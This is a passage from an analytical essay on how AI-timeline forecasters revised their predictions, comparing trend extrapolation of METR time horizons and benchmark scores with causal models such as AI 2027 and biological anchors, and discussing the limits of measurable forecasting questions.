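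The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier again, which looks more like overreaction. That would be a harsh judgment, because there were only four or five revisions, the group changed its model and milestones along the way, and real news arrived in both directions. The group's reasons are more revealing than its dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 counts as evidence several times. The group added the model's time horizon to its data, which helped shorten the estimated doubling time. Kokotajlo was also so impressed with the model that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Each step is defensible, but together they give a lot of weight to one model.

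Some changes in people's forecasts are only noise in their introspection. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* described their position, corrected the description after rechecking their numbers, and said their views weren't very stable on reflection. A shift of a few months in anyone's median probably means very little.

In August the group felt somewhat more confident, partly because Kokotajlo had estimated the date of an automated coder in three ways and got nearly the same answer each time. METR's report came out less than three months later. Lifland and colleagues calculate that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as METR's figures imply. A calibrated forecaster would be this surprised about once in 25 forecasts, so it could be bad luck. The group treats it as a fault in the model and is looking for the cause, which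 seems right. If the model was wrong, a large revision in November was justified, and the group's mistake was to become more confident in August.

Wiblin also had to reverse himself, though less was at stake. In January he had argued that more than half of the capability gains of 2025 might have come from letting models think for longer, which would make AI uneconomic. He partly withdrew this when Redwood Research found that the cost of AI on METR's tasks had stayed at about 3% of the human cost. In July he judged that Mythos Preview had not started a permanently faster trend, because its successor two months later had improved at the old rate. METR's later data went against him, but he had warned that two data points weren't enough to settle the question and that a faster next release would be important. Readers therefore knew in advance what evidence should change his mind.

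Forecasters can also overreact to a signal and still end up with a more accurate forecast. When OpenAI's o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% in December 2024, the median forecast of AI Digest's respondents moved from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it, which cut the error by about two thirds.

### Trends or explanations?

Forecasters have had successes both by extrapolating trends and by reasoning from causes, but over about a year, extrapolation has been hard to beat. Ho and colleagues tested it on the scale behind ECI by fitting a straight line to the best models up to September 2024 and comparing it with the following year. The line was slightly too low because reasoning models arrived just then and accounted for every later advance of the frontier. Ho and colleagues had deliberately chosen about the worst possible date for the method, so the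 small error is encouraging.

It isn't the same as a forecast, though, because nobody had the scale in September 2024. They built it in 2025, when they already knew which benchmarks would matter. They have since predicted that, if the trend continues, AI will have a time horizon of about 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks.

A trend forecast published beforehand was also too low. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt argued against that prediction and extended METR's trend to horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached both in the spring.

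In the AI Digest survey, clever arguments often made forecasts worse. Some respondents forecast too low on Cybench because they thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores, which would suggest dangerous hacking ability. Others correctly argued that companies were training hard for SWE-bench Verified and that scores climb quickly in the middle of their range, but their forecasts were too high. Epoch AI's own writer thought 75% was a reasonable forecast for FrontierMath because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The result was 40.7%. In each case the forecaster had identified a real factor but had no good way of knowing how much it would change the score.

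Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 had the same weakness on a larger scale. It estimated how much computation AGI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain, and how soon companies could afford it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says the report got nearly all the hard premises right, including the importance of computing power, but that its central date, in the 2050s, was about twenty years too late. Since AGI hasn't arrived, that judgment compares the date with what people now believe, not with the actual outcome. Cotra had moved her own estimate to 2040 by 2022, which shows that sound causal reasoning can produce a date its author soon abandons.

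*AI 2027*, however, predicted that AI would begin to speed up AI research, which no one could have predicted by extending a line on a chart. Its authors have compared the scenario with reality several times. Early in 2026 they judged that events were moving at about 65% of its pace, and in August at 70% to 90%. Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things that are easy to count, such as benchmark scores and data centres, while the AI-driven speed-up of research was at only 17% of the prediction. That was a good objection at the time, but by November, if METR is right, the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

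Forecasts based on trends have predicted how far a score will rise in a year more accurately than those based on explanations, though they were furthest off when the methods of AI development changed. Explanations have been more useful for suggesting what kind of change might come, but poor for predicting when it would come or how large it would be. Forecasters could reasonably take their central forecast from the trend and use explanations to widen the range, mostly upwards because past forecasts have usually been too low.

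Simple extrapolation and causal modeling now nearly agree on when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, and the dates are soon enough to check. After METR's report, most of Lifland and colleagues' simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their causal model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. The methods agree partly because most of them rely on the same evidence from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz also warns that small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can lead to very large differences in dates.

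### What the questions leave out

All of these scores come from questions that somebody could write down and settle. Sempere complains that forecasting tournaments choose questions for that reason, and that the questions have little connection to any decision. One early question asked how many papers on language processing would appear on a preprint server by 2030. A forecaster could answer many such questions correctly and still have no idea whether AI was about to transform research.

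Even simple questions can change or become unusable before they resolve. AI Digest had to abandon its question on persuasion because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so forecasters were partly predicting results on a test that didn't exist yet. The poll on the country's main problem may also have measured the wrong thing. *AI 2027* relied on the same poll and counts public attention as its biggest error, but it considers AI plainly more prominent than a year ago and suggests that another measure might have been better.

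A more serious problem is that measurable tasks are also the ones AI learns fastest. RE-Bench is supposed to represent AI research, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike work on a company's millions of lines of code. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* he puts the ratio at around 20. On real work inside AI companies, time horizons are shorter than on METR's tasks, as Naam found.

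Forecasters who did well on benchmarks overestimated public concern about AI, as one would expect from the bias in the questions. But they underestimated revenue, which depends on whether customers find AI useful, by a factor of two, even though they were among the people most enthusiastic about AI. Forecasters therefore can't correct for that bias just by lowering all their estimates.

Wiblin would most like to know whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones, but he knows of no test that can compare the two. The closest he has found is two real businesses that Andon Labs has put AI in charge of, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The café is still open, but its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months, and its AI manager ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. The shop had lost about $30,000 in three months. Wiblin says that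 if either began to compete successfully with businesses run by people, he would take it as strong evidence that AGI was close.
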